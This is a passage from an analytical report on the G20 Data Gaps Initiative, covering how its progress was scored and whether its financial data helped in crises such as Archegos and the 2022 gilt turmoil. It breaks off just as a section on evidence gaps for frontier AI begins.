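Officials can learn something about a firm that does not report to them by asking the banks that lend to it. A hedge fund usually borrows from several prime brokers, which are banks that finance funds and handle their trades. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own and borrows $5 billion from each of four banks to buy bonds. A bank that knew only about its own loan would calculate that the fund had $6 billion of bonds and leverage of 6. In fact, the fund has $21 billion of bonds and leverage of 21. A 5 per cent fall in the price of the bonds would cost it $1.05 billion, more than its own $1 billion.

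Adding up the four loans would reveal the problem without any report from the fund. The International Data Hub might be able to do this if all four banks reported to it and each listed the fund among its largest counterparties. In several countries, however, only the bank regulator can see banks' reports on their lending to funds, only the market regulator can see the funds' own reports, and the two may be unable to combine their records. If a Cayman Islands fund borrowed in London to buy American bonds, officials would have to overcome this obstacle in three jurisdictions.

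The central bank of a country where funds are based may not have a clear view either. According to Hedgeweek, the Central Bank of Ireland warned in 2026 that gaps in its data prevented authorities from reliably identifying basis trades by Irish hedge funds. Irish funds report to the central bank, so regulating a firm is not enough if its returns do not cover the relevant activity.

There is a case for accepting some ignorance about firms outside the boundary. If a family office buys shares with its own money and loses half of it, the loss falls mostly on the family. The office endangers others when it borrows, but then its lenders are often banks that supervisors can question. On this view, better reporting by banks would catch most of the risk to others at far less cost than requiring every private investor to report.

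The argument works fairly well for hedge funds and less well for private credit. A private credit fund can raise money from pension funds and insurers and lend it to companies with little help from a bank. If many such funds stopped lending at once, the companies would suffer first, and there might be little warning in banks' records. A law requiring these funds to report would have to define them, and the authorities in the FSB's exercise have no standard definition. The FSB included a report on private credit in its 2026 work programme, but because of the delay to the test case, the task force is unlikely to turn to the subject before 2027.

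## Targets, progress scores and new subjects, 2015–2026

Banks and non-banks were the initiative's hardest subjects, but most of the recommendations concerned ordinary national statistics. For these, the organisers needed a way to tell whether some twenty governments were making progress. IMF and FSB staff did not set benchmarks for calling a recommendation complete until September 2014, five years after the G20 endorsed the recommendations. A year later they reported the "substantial completion" of all twenty recommendations, according to the IMF's list of progress reports.

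That same year, the FSB had only just decided to proceed with the third stage of the bank template. A recommendation could therefore count as complete before the data existed. Completion probably meant that the agencies had done what the recommendation asked of them, which was often to investigate or encourage something. The FSB later acknowledged that the participating economies still needed to make the data they provided more consistent.

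### Targets with deadlines

The second phase aimed at regular publication, so many of its recommendations specified how often economies should report and how long they could take, and some had a final year. These are some of the targets on the IMF's web page for the recommendations:

| Subject | Target for G20 economies |
|---|---|
| Financial Soundness Indicators | Seven indicators every quarter, within one quarter |
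| Debt securities issued | Every quarter, within four months |
| Countries' foreign assets and debts | Every quarter, within one quarter, with a breakdown by currency |
| Cross-border portfolio investment | Twice a year, within six and a half months; all economies by 2021 |
| Cross-border direct investment | Every year, within nine months; inward investment by 2019, outward as well by 2021 |
| International banking statistics | All agreed improvements by 2021 |
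| Accounts and balance sheets by sector | Every year and every quarter by 2021 |

Outsiders can check targets like these against a calendar. Some were also much stricter than earlier practice. The target for portfolio investment, for instance, set an interval and a delay about half those of the IMF's survey in 2010.

Some subjects had a second, more ambitious tier. For the sector accounts, this was a set of tables showing who owes whom, such as how much of companies' debt is held by banks and how much by pension funds. For debt securities, governments wrote down what they would deliver, and the organisers followed up these "self-commitments" with questionnaires on the targets for 2018 and 2021.

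The wording was weaker for harder subjects. The FSB was to "investigate" the template for insurers and the legal and technical obstacles to combining countries' records of derivatives trades. The IMF was to investigate collecting figures on how much banks within a country differ from one another, and it planned to start collecting them by the end of 2021, when the phase was due to finish. Most of the firm deadlines therefore applied to data that statisticians already knew how to produce, while several of the gaps most closely related to the financial crisis had no firm deadline.

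IMF and FSB staff summarised each economy's progress in a table with traffic-light colours. They also published a 2019 status report based on governments' self-assessments. Comparing governments publicly is meant to embarrass the slow ones. Officials who met in Cape Town in June 2025 credited this peer pressure with driving progress, according to the IMF's *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference Key Takeaways* (2025). They had experienced the pressure first-hand, although they were also assessing their own programme.

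### What remained unfinished in 2021

When the second phase ended in December 2021, some economies still had gaps in eight subjects, according to the IMF: securities financing, securities statistics, sector accounts, countries' foreign assets and debts, international banking statistics, companies' cross-border exposures, public debt and commercial property prices.

IMF and FSB staff had put six of the eight in the easier group in 2010, because concepts and some data collection already existed. Commercial property prices, the weakest of these in 2010, were still on the list eleven years later. An agreed concept was evidently not enough to get data from every government.

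The FSB and the IMF included a plan for the unfinished work in their 2022 closing report and were to keep monitoring that work every year. The IMF's October 2025 progress report still had an annex on it, almost four years after the phase ended.

Bert Kroese, the IMF's chief statistician, gave a more favourable account in Cape Town. He said that over 140 countries used the IMF's 2019 guide to compile soundness indicators, and that more than 30 jurisdictions now compiled detailed data on non-bank finance. He also pointed to better sector accounts and more detailed and timely government finance statistics. These are real gains in coverage, but they are mostly improvements to statistics that existed in some form before the crisis.

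### How the third phase chose its subjects

In 2009, IMF and FSB staff asked officials what information they had lacked in a crisis. For the third phase, the staff started from the current concerns of finance ministers and central bank governors. The ministers and governors endorsed a concept note in 2021 and received a first workplan in July 2022. They asked for a version that took better account of countries' circumstances, and welcomed the revised version that October. The organisers consulted the participating economies several times between April and September, mainly to balance the demand for data against what statistical offices could produce.

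Half of the fourteen recommendations were about climate change. Ministers wanted to track progress towards the emissions pledges that the G20 economies had updated under the Paris Agreement. The figures on household income and wealth were meant to show governments who was benefiting from growth. On financial technology, policymakers wanted to monitor risks from new kinds of lending and money, and to see how technology affected people's access to financial services. The last two recommendations were about gaining access to data that companies and government departments already had, and sharing them safely.

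This was far from the original purpose. In its short explanations of the fourteen recommendations, the IMF cites global financial stability only for fintech credit, which is lending through digital platforms. The ten jurisdictions that answered the FSB's first request for figures in 2024 reported only about $40 billion of such lending by non-banks, a tiny fraction of the FSB's narrow measure of non-bank finance.

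Some of the climate and household data could still help people who monitor financial risk. The IMF is building an online map that combines forecasts of floods, drought and heat with the locations of people, buildings and economic output. Officials could use it to look for banks' vulnerabilities. The South African Reserve Bank told the Cape Town conference that it could use household figures to find the groups most exposed to debt.

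Household distribution had also appeared in both earlier phases, first as recommendation 16 in 2009. The third phase split it into separate recommendations for income and wealth. Officials have now been working on this gap for more than fifteen years.

### The readiness test

In 2025 the IMF rated how ready each of the first twelve recommendations was. It looked for an agreed method, source data and a reporting template. It rated a recommendation high if it had all three, moderate if it had two, and low if it had fewer. Eight were rated high and four moderate. The IMF left out the last two recommendations, on data access and sharing, and is developing a separate assessment for them.

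The test is useful because it separates delays that international experts need to resolve from those that a government needs to resolve. A government cannot be blamed for failing to publish a figure for climate subsidies if nobody has agreed how to define them. Once all three inputs exist, the government is responsible for the next step.

The ratings are somewhat generous. The recommendation on greenhouse gases was rated high although the template for carbon footprints was still in development, and the one on household wealth was rated high based on draft guidance. The test also does not cover whether statisticians are legally allowed to use the source data, which matters a good deal for digital money.

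### Crypto-assets as a test case

Digital money received a high rating. The task team had based its definitions on the latest international manuals for national accounts and the balance of payments, and the participating economies had endorsed its three templates. Central banks and stablecoin issuers report how much they have issued and which sectors hold it, with foreign holders shown separately. Custodians, which hold crypto-assets for customers, report these holdings in a template with one part for broad categories, such as stablecoins, and another for individual crypto-assets.

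The task team marked some items as core and others as advanced, so that a country with little information could start with broad totals. Countries could use almost any plausible source, including regulatory returns, household surveys, commercial data and software that tracks transactions on a blockchain. They were to explain their sources and methods in accompanying notes.

This flexibility gets more countries to report but makes their figures harder to compare. Suppose a Spanish resident keeps $10,000 of stablecoins with a custodian in Brazil. A Spanish household survey might pick up the holding, but returns from Spanish custodians would miss it. The Brazilian custodian has the record, so Spain needs Brazil to share it. This is why the task team wanted countries to share data internationally. It also wanted them to start before the data were good, because even a return reporting no activity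 would mean a country had a system in place if the market grew.

The trial ran from 15 July to 15 November 2025. The IMF's *Recommendation III.11 Digital Money* asked participants to email completed spreadsheets on 16 November, preferably in one submission per country. The task team planned to release the results in March 2026 and use them to improve the templates.

Spain's central bank said in Cape Town that it could offer very little data. An EU law on crypto-assets had created a legal framework for stablecoins, but Spain had not yet authorised any issuers. Even if it did, supervisors would collect the data for their own purposes, and statisticians would face legal and procedural barriers to using it. The bank expected to report only core items, and even that depended on future legal agreements. Argentina's securities regulator requires crypto firms to register and report, but does not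 ask them for the information in the templates.

Both countries had a method, a template and a regulator with some authority over the firms, but neither could complete the template. A government that collects data for one purpose often has no right to use them for another. When the IMF surveyed governments about the third phase as a whole, some said they were still waiting for agreements between their own agencies that would give them access to the data they needed.

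### The results in August 2025

For each recommendation, a government chooses one of four answers. "Closed" means it publishes the data on an official website. "Being addressed" means it has a programme of work, or a plan for one, with resources allocated. "Not material" means the missing data do not hold back policy in that country. "Not an immediate priority" means the data are needed for effective policy but the government cannot spare the resources. The 25 economies give 300 answers in total across the 12 recommendations.

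| Recommendation | Readiness | Closed | Being addressed | Not material | Not a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas accounts and carbon footprints | High | 7 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Energy accounts | High | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Carbon footprint of foreign direct investment | Moderate | 5 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Climate finance | High | 0 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Forward-looking climate risks | Moderate | 1 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
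| Subsidies that affect the climate | Moderate | 0 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Spending on climate mitigation and adaptation | Moderate | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Household income, consumption and saving | High | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Household wealth | High | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fintech credit | High | 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Digital money | High | 0 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Access to finance through technology | High | 0 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
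| **Total** | | **38** | **187** | **5** | **70** |

Less than 13 per cent of the gaps were closed, with about two years left. More than half of the closed gaps were in energy and greenhouse gas accounts, which had an international accounting standard before the phase began. Energy accounts improved during the year, from 11 economies to 14.

For recommendations with high readiness, 16 per cent of gaps were closed, against 6 per cent for those with moderate readiness. But without energy and greenhouse gases, the figure for high readiness falls to about 7 per cent. The three inputs may be necessary, but on these figures they are not enough to get data published quickly.

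A count of closed gaps can also understate progress. No economy had closed the gap on climate finance, but 22 had made written commitments covering more than 20,000 new data series on green bonds and shares. Most planned to deliver the figures in stages up to the end of 2027. If they keep to this schedule, the count will be much higher by the end of the phase.

### Weaknesses in the scoring

Governments mostly score themselves. In 2025 the heads of the task teams made a first assessment of each economy, and the IMF used that assessment when a government did not answer the survey. This is better than leaving a blank, but the table can show a government as working on a gap when the government has not reported doing so.

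"Being addressed" covers everything from a country that publishes trial figures to one that has only planned a programme, so the 187 answers in this category give little idea of how much data will arrive, or when. The 70 answers in the last column are more informative, because they show that governments, or the task teams on their behalf, had accepted that the data were needed and that nobody would produce them soon. A voluntary programme can obtain such admissions fairly easily, but it can do little to fill the gaps.

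A gap can count as closed even if the economy hasn't met the full target. Most recommendations also have an easier "second-best" target. For household distribution, South Africa aimed at the second-best target, which it could meet by publishing every three years. For the carbon footprint of foreign investment, a gap counted as closed if the economy had supplied the necessary inputs, although the task team still had to estimate the footprint for every economy. The IMF's table lists five of these gaps as closed, but a footnote refers to four and adds that they meet only the second-best target.

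The total also weights every answer equally, so energy accounts for Argentina count as much as digital money for the United States. The EU and five of its member states each have their own column, so a single EU law can help close six gaps.

The IMF has corrected at least two of the reported scores. In 2024, South Korea and the EU reported that they had closed the gap on household income, consumption and saving, but neither was publishing the figures within 18 months of the period they describe, as the target requires. In 2025 the IMF changed both ratings to "being addressed", which reduced the number of closed gaps from four to two. The IMF could make this correction because the target included a time limit that outsiders could check. A government's claim to have a plan would be much harder to challenge.

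The requirement to publish would not work for every kind of data. Because the bank data in the hub are confidential, the gap they fill could never count as closed under this definition, however useful supervisors found the data.

### Measuring access to data

Eleven economies said access to private and administrative data, or data sharing, had improved over the year. Ten reported no change and four did not answer. The largest change was in the EU, which revised its law on statistics in December 2024. Private companies that hold relevant data now have a general obligation to make them available for official European statistics.

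The Dutch statistical office has such access and uses tax, pension, employment and property records for the whole population to work out how income and wealth are distributed. South Africa relies on a household survey, whose totals for spending and financial assets are very different from those in the national accounts. Legal barriers keep its statisticians from using some other sources.

To compare countries, the task team for the last two recommendations wrote a questionnaire for statistical organisations, with yes-or-no questions about law and policy, leadership, governance, and technology and skills. The tool averages the scores for these four areas to give a mark out of 100. Averaging is a poor choice because an office that scored zero on law and policy but perfectly on everything else would get 75 and an "intermediate" rating, even if it had no legal right to the data. The tool is still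 experimental, and the team plans to add more questions before testing it with volunteers.

### Adding and retiring subjects

By 2025 some task teams had nearly finished their work, and the organisers wanted a rule for winding them down. The Inter-Agency Group proposed three conditions: an agreed method, a reporting template, and at least one round of publication by every economy that had committed to a target. A recommendation that met all three would move from "implementation" to "monitoring", freeing people to work on new gaps.

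The last condition has two weaknesses. Economies that never made a commitment do not count, so a recommendation could move to monitoring while several large countries published nothing. A single round of publication also does not show that a government will keep producing the data. Officials in Cape Town supported the idea but did not want the rule to be automatic. They preferred the conditions to start a discussion among the national coordinators, who would decide. They also wanted monitoring to include reviews by other countries and regular tracking of progress.

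Views were more divided on how to add subjects. A programme that changes its list often can respond to new risks, but statistical offices need years to build a data series and may lose interest if priorities keep changing. The Inter-Agency Group agreed to draft a procedure for closing recommendations and to look at how to add new ones, and promised to include both in the 2026 progress report.

### The American presidency in 2026

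The third phase depended on the G20's continued interest, and the conference organisers had already identified shifting policy priorities as a risk. *US eyes back to basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency* (Daily Dispatch, July 2025) quoted American sources on plans to keep only the leaders' summit and the finance meetings, and to drop the groups on energy, health, commerce and the environment. The initiative reports to finance ministers, so this change did not remove its place in the G20. But half of its recommendations were about climate change, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had urged the IMF and the World Bank to concentrate on financial stability and development instead of climate finance.

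In a summary that October, the G20 chair welcomed the initiative's work on non-banks and financial innovation but did not mention its work on climate or households. Yet the third phase has no separate recommendation on non-bank finance, although the FSB collects the fintech credit data through its non-bank monitoring.

The US Treasury's *Secretary Bessent Announces 2026 G20 Finance Track Agenda* (2026) listed priorities including financial regulation, global imbalances, debt transparency and digital assets, but not climate, household distribution or the initiative. Ministers and governors meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September welcomed the "streamlining" of the finance meetings. Kanth's *Finance* (2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, called the word a euphemism for dropping climate and inequality in favour of American priorities.

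The ministers still wanted better data. In the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), they asked the IMF and the OECD to improve data on global imbalances, including on government policies that distort trade. They encouraged more countries to join a World Bank exercise that compares lenders' and borrowers' records of the same debts. They also looked forward to an FSB summary of what data exist on stablecoins, but the statement does not mention the initiative's own stablecoin template or the trial. China objected to the paragraph containing the request for data on imbalances.

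The initiative can continue for some time without a mention from ministers, because international agencies run the task teams and governments had already made plans that extend to 2027. A trial of the templates for climate subsidies and spending was due to run until December 2026, and the next round of household data was planned for the end of the year. The greater risk is that governments may feel less pressure, since annual reports to ministers matter less if ministers do not discuss them.

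The IMF had planned the next global conference for June 2026. The central banks of Brazil and South Africa had hosted the previous two during their countries' presidencies, but the IMF did not need an American host, since it had held the 2023 conference at its own headquarters. It is unclear whether the 2026 conference took place. On 5 June the IMF's conference page still listed the Cape Town conference as the most recent, and the Asheville statement contains no reference to a conference or to the progress report that was to contain the new rules.

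## Whether the new data helped in later crises, 2020–2026

A completed recommendation shows at most that data exist, not that anyone made a better decision because of them. In 2011 the FSB conceded that nobody could know whether officials would have acted differently with the missing data, and added that no data collection could replace sound policy and judgement. It was more confident that the lack of good data had badly limited officials' ability to act together in time.

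The same uncertainty applies to later crises, since nobody can rerun one without the data. But researchers can check what officials could see beforehand, whether any of the initiative's datasets covered the problem, and what information turned out to be missing. Four episodes are useful tests: the market turmoil of March 2020, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, the British government bond crisis of 2022 and the bank failures of 2023.

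### The dash for cash, March 2020

As the pandemic spread, investors sold almost anything they could to raise cash, including American government bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. Banks and funds outside the United States also ran short of dollars. The Federal Reserve lent dollars through swap lines to other central banks, which lent them to banks in their own countries.

The initiative had helped provide one relevant warning. The BIS had started to publish more detail on which kinds of non-bank the world's banks dealt with, addressing a gap that IMF and FSB staff had identified in 2009. *Non-bank counterparties in international banking*, a 2019 BIS article, used the new detail to show that banks' positions with non-bank financial firms were growing. Officials could see from this roughly where trouble might spread, but not which funds would have to sell.

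The dollar shortage was harder to see because much of the debt came from currency swaps. If a Japanese insurer exchanges yen for $1 billion today and agrees to reverse the exchange in three months, it owes $1 billion that does not appear on its balance sheet. In 2022 the BIS estimated that such hidden dollar debts exceeded $80 trillion, according to The Standard's *BIS warns of US$80tn hidden FX swap debt*. Banks outside the United States had about twice as much hidden dollar debt as they had on their balance sheets, and the same was true of non-banks there. The BIS still lacked direct information on how large the problem was and where it lay, two years after the squeeze and thirteen years after the G20 endorsed the first list of gaps.

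The swap lines worked anyway, because a central bank can offer dollars without knowing who needs them. Banks that are short of dollars will borrow them. Better data would have been more useful earlier, when supervisors could still have asked firms to rely less on short-term dollars.

The FSB's data collection on securities financing should have shown how much investors had borrowed against their bonds, but the United States was not reporting to it. In its November 2020 review of the turmoil, the FSB said that leveraged investors may have added to the strain in government bond markets, and it called for a better understanding of non-bank finance, including its links with banks and its links across borders.

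### Archegos, March 2021

Archegos, an American family office that invested its founder's fortune, is the closest thing to a direct test of the common form, because several large banks dealt with it and none knew its total position. The fortune had grown from $500 million in 2012 to almost $10 billion by the end of 2020. When Archegos defaulted on 26 March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at the Japanese bank Nomura.

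Archegos mostly used total return swaps instead of buying shares. In such a swap, the bank buys the shares and pays the client any rise in their price, while the client pays the bank for any fall. The client puts up only a deposit, called initial margin. With a 20 per cent margin, a client with $100 million can take a $500 million position. In 2019 the average margin on Archegos's swaps at Credit Suisse fell from 20 to 7.5 per cent. At 7.5 per cent, the same $100 million supports a position of about $1.3 billion, and a 7.5 per cent fall in the shares costs the client its whole deposit.

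The swaps also hid Archegos's positions. American investors must disclose holdings of more than 5 per cent of a company's shares, but the rule did not count swaps. As a family office, Archegos was exempt from the reports hedge funds file. American rules on reporting these swaps took effect only in November 2021.

European authorities did have some of the data. EU law requires firms to report their derivatives trades to trade repositories. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, later examined these records and found hundreds of trades between Archegos and eight EU counterparties. The positions grew by about 365 per cent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80 per cent of the bets on rising prices. A week before the default, the position in one stock was almost twice its average daily trading volume, so the banks could not all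 sell quickly without driving the price down.

The analysts concluded that there had been warning signs two months before Archegos collapsed. But they already knew which firm to look up, whereas a supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick it out from all the others in the records. The analysts also saw only part of the firm's activity, because most of what was reported in 2020 had gone through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of that year. According to Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, risk managers at banks doubted that the records would prevent a similar collapse, partly because the banks could not see one another's trades.

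The International Data Hub could have revealed Archegos only if the banks involved reported to it, and Nomura, for one, was not a G-SIB. Archegos also had to be among each bank's 50 largest counterparties, which was far from certain because banks ranked derivatives by potential exposure, an estimate of what they might lose. For example, a bank might have $20 billion of swaps with a client that has posted $1.5 billion of margin. If the bank assumes that the shares could fall 10 per cent before it sells them, its potential loss is $2 billion minus the margin, or $500 million, which might not be enough to put the client in a large bank's top 50.

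Timing was less of an obstacle. A list for the end of February, delivered within three days, would have reached Basel about three weeks before the default. The hub's staff could then have told supervisors that several banks shared a large client. But the lists name counterparties, not the shares behind a swap, so they would not have shown that the banks all held the same few stocks. The trade records were better suited to finding this danger, but they were split between jurisdictions. Because the hub's reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Archegos appeared in them.

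More data might not have prevented Credit Suisse's losses, because the bank could already see its own swaps with Archegos and had accepted a thin margin on them. ESMA noted that some banks had not demanded appropriate margin for such large and concentrated positions. The episode did not threaten the wider system, since markets were calm and the banks had enough capital to absorb the losses.

### British government bonds, September 2022

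Many British pension schemes had used a strategy called liability-driven investment. They borrowed against government bonds (gilts) to buy more gilts, so that the value of their assets would move in line with the value of the pensions they had promised. When gilt prices fell, the lenders asked for more collateral.

In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The interest rate on thirty-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in less than a week, which means their prices fell steeply. Funds running the strategy had to find collateral quickly, and many did so by selling gilts, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion of gilts over two and a half weeks.

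The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already examined pension schemes' leverage in 2018 and said that it needed closer monitoring. But officials lacked regular, detailed data on which schemes had borrowed how much and how quickly they could raise cash. A House of Commons committee that reported on the episode in 2023 wanted regulators to collect more of this data. Many of the funds the schemes invested in were also based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so the British authorities did not supervise them directly.

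The initiative's datasets were poorly suited to this crisis. The FSB's narrow measure of non-bank finance normally leaves out pension funds because savers cannot rush to withdraw from them, but here the demand for cash came from lenders. The securities financing collection was meant to cover this kind of borrowing, but the United Kingdom did not report to it. British authorities had their own transaction records, so the larger problem was working out from them how each fund would cope with a sudden fall in prices.

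### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its published accounts for the end of 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, against about $16 billion of equity. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next.

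The FSB had designed its common form for G-SIBs, and the bank was not one. This hardly mattered, since anyone could see the losses in its accounts and its supervisors knew much more. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

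Credit Suisse was a G-SIB and had been in trouble for years. The bank itself reported that clients had moved about 110 billion Swiss francs out in the last quarter of 2022. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. In a review that December, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, said it had inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action. FINMA blamed the bank's management and asked for stronger legal powers, including the power to fine banks.

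The hub's data may have been more useful on the weekend of the sale than in the years before. If Swiss officials were considering letting the bank fail, they and foreign officials could have used the counterparty lists to estimate which other banks would lose money. In 2011 the FSB had also suggested that officials could use such data to reassure markets. The lists of funding providers would have been less helpful, because the clients leaving Credit Suisse were mostly individuals, each too small to appear among a bank's 40 largest sources of funding.

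### Private credit in 2026

The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (May 2026) describes a risk that has not yet led to a crisis. It puts the market at $1.5–2 trillion at the end of 2024, including about $1 trillion in the United States, an estimate that authorities based mostly on regulatory returns. They had identified only $0.5 trillion in the monitoring exercise published five months earlier, which suggests that a more determined search, with the United States taking part, could find much of the rest.

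Banks' exposure was less certain. FSB members could find about $220 billion of credit lines from banks to private credit funds, but commercial data suggested more than twice that. Either figure is less than 0.5 per cent of the banking system's assets, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026). But the lending is concentrated. In the United States, five banks had provided 63 per cent of the loans committed to one common type of private credit fund.

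Two American companies, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car dealer and lender Tricolor, defaulted in late 2025. Both had hidden some of their debts, and fraud seems to have played a part. In some of these cases, banks had lent to the company, to private credit funds that had lent to it, and to other investors exposed to it. Creditors in 11 jurisdictions were involved, and several of the links became fully clear only when the companies defaulted. Markets recovered quickly, but officials had again learned about a shared borrower too late. In May 2026, HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of a British mortgage lender, according to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks growing private credit ties*.

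Some obstacles are basic. EU funds report only their five largest holdings individually, and many private loans have no standard code, so authorities cannot add up what one borrower owes to several lenders. The United Kingdom finds private credit funds partly by searching for keywords in their returns. Switzerland has no dedicated data collection. American regulators had a breakdown of bank lending by type of credit facility, but legal restrictions limited how much of it they could share with the FSB.

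The FSB listed core measures that authorities could use, such as banks' lending to private credit funds as a share of their assets, and urged them to agree on definitions. The work is urgent partly because borrowers are becoming more alike. AI-related companies accounted for 34 per cent of private credit deals in 2025, twice the average of the previous five years, so a downturn in that industry could hurt many lenders at once. The FSB promised only to explore ways of dealing with the data problems.

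### Three kinds of failure

In some of these cases, nobody had collected the information. In others, an authority held it but could not share it or combine it with what others held. Sometimes officials or banks had seen the warning but not done enough about it.

| Episode | Not collected | Held, but not shared or combined | Seen, but not acted on enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Who owed dollars through currency swaps | National data on investors' borrowing against bonds | Banks' growing links with non-banks |
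| Archegos | The firm's own positions; American swap reports | EU and British trade records | Credit Suisse's thin margin on its own swaps |
| Gilts | Regular data on pension schemes' leverage | Data on funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg | The Bank of England's concerns in 2018 |
| Bank failures of 2023 | Little of importance | Little of importance, as far as outsiders can tell | Published losses and withdrawals; supervisors' own findings |
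| Private credit | Common codes for loans and borrowers | Some American data on bank lending | Too early to judge |

The initiative is best at filling gaps where nobody collects the information, because experts can agree on a definition and governments can then gather the data. It has made less progress on data sharing, which often depends on changes in national law. It has almost no influence over whether supervisors act on what they know. A supervisor that sees a bank taking too much risk needs the authority and the will to stop it, and progress tables don't measure either.

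Placing a case in the last column is easier in hindsight. Thousands of supervisory findings never lead to a bank failure, and officials who acted on every warning would do much harm. In *The Great Financial Crisis*, the BIS economist Claudio Borio (2013) argued that crises happen mainly because people misread statistics or fail to act on them, and only secondarily because statistics are missing. The same credit boom can look healthy to one official and dangerous to another, and data alone have rarely settled the argument. Borio thought simple signs had given warning before 2008, such as credit and property prices both rising far above their trends.

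### What the organisers can point to

The IMF and the FSB were more positive when they published their closing report on the second phase in 2022. In an announcement reposted by the document library Policy Commons, they said policymakers now better understood the risks their economies faced. They credited cooperation, peer pressure and the G20's support. But they were assessing a programme they ran, and the claim is too general to check.

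The October 2020 progress report is also of limited help on the pandemic. According to the IMF's summary, it set out the challenges economies had faced and the steps remaining for 2021. This is evidence of how hard it was to keep producing statistics, but the summary does not mention any decision made better by the new data.

The documented uses are mostly in analysis. The IMF has included the core soundness indicators in its twice-yearly report on global financial stability since April 2011. Researchers and officials use the IMF's survey of cross-border investment to trace links between countries, and the 2019 BIS article relied on the improved banking statistics. None of this proves that the data prevented a loss. Supervisors may have better examples from the hub, but its confidentiality rules make these hard to publish, so the hub has probably been more useful than the public record shows.

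### Collecting data for the last crisis

Scholars have criticised the initiative's assumptions as well as its results. Moschella and Clegg (2013), in *The Managers of Information*, called it "a job half done". They described "data rushes" at the IMF after each crisis. After Mexico's crisis of 1994 the IMF created its main data standard, and after the Asian crisis of 1997 it developed the soundness indicators and expanded its survey of cross-border investment. In their view, the IMF kept collecting more data because it believed that markets would be stable if everyone had enough information. It had done much less to understand how financial shocks spread, which was the subject of only about 2 per cent of its research between 2005 and 2008.

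They were judging the first few years of the programme, and mostly the IMF's part in it, but their main point has held up fairly well. The failures of 2023 had much more to do with how people interpreted the figures and acted on them than with missing figures. The FSB's task force on non-bank data now plans to agree on a way of analysing risks before it works on the data.

The criticism that data collectors follow the last crisis also has some merit. The BIS made similar improvements to its banking statistics after the debt crisis in developing countries in the early 1980s and again after the Asian crisis. But Borio saw a practical reason for this, which is that few people want to pay for new data in calm times, and those who object to the cost usually win. Reformers therefore have to use the short period after a crisis, when everyone agrees that something was missing. *International financial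 crises*, a speech published by the BIS, gives the example of the central banker Alexander Lamfalussy, who warned of the Latin American debt crisis well before it happened. Central banks adopted something like his proposals for collecting and sharing data only after 2007, about three decades later.

Borio also doubted that the hub's most closely guarded data, on what banks owed one another, were the right priority. He thought they were at best "nice to have" for preventing a crisis, though valuable for managing one. He expected more damage to come from banks holding similar assets and depending on similar funding. In the Archegos case, which supports his view, banks lost money because they were all selling the same shares. He gave priority to better data on property prices and to complete, comparable accounts for the world's large banks. His preference for bank accounts may reflect his job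 at the BIS, which specialises in banking statistics, but Silicon Valley Bank's accounts did contain the most important warning about that bank.

### How measurement shapes the idea of risk

Critics also argue that deciding what to count changes what overseers think risk is. Kranke and Yarrow (2019), in *The Global Governance of Systemic Risk*, studied how the FSB and the IMF had made systemic risk measurable. Both bodies said that such risk belongs to the whole system and arises from the connections within it, but in practice they listed important institutions or countries and scored each one. Anything below the threshold then looked safe, and so did the rest of the system.

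In 2015 the FSB tried to extend its list of systemically important institutions to investment funds. It proposed looking at funds with more than $100 billion of assets, partly to keep the number manageable. Asset managers replied that size is a poor measure of risk, because a very large fund holding shares that are easy to sell may be safer than a small one with heavy debts. They had an obvious interest in staying off the list, but the argument is sound. Archegos's banks lost more than the firm's own capital, which was almost $10 billion at the end of 2020, about a tenth of the proposed threshold.

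The IMF had a similar difficulty in deciding which countries officially posed a risk to the financial system. It required regular checks of 29 economies with important financial sectors, but a slightly different cut-off would have added five more, including Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

The criticism fits these lists better than it fits the initiative's data as a whole. The hub's counterparty lists record connections, though only the largest connections of selected banks, and the FSB sorts non-banks by what they do. The British pension schemes show how a category can mislead even without a size threshold.

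Mügge and Linsi argued that economic statisticians want figures that are comparable between countries, continuous over time, reliable and consistent with other statistics. Each aim is reasonable, but together they make it difficult to measure anything new. Changing a definition to include a new kind of loan, for instance, breaks the series that lets users see a trend. The initiative has the same problem, since its targets reward regular publication of comparable data.

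The FSB had anticipated some of this. The designers of the common form had asked about future risks and allowed for unplanned requests. This is a fair reply to the claim that they looked only at past risks, but weaker evidence that the form would catch new ones. The five days' notice they proposed would have left enough time in February 2021 to ask banks about Archegos, but someone would first have had to suspect a problem.

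## What is missing from the evidence on frontier AI, 2023–2026

Nobody has yet done for frontier AI what IMF and FSB staff did for finance in 2009, when they asked officials what information they had lacked and named a body to work on most of the gaps. The closest equivalents are two international reviews of AI research that note where the evidence was too thin to support a conclusion. Some governments have begun to require reports from developers, and since 2023 a group of academics has scored how much developers publish.

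### Gaps named by two expert panels

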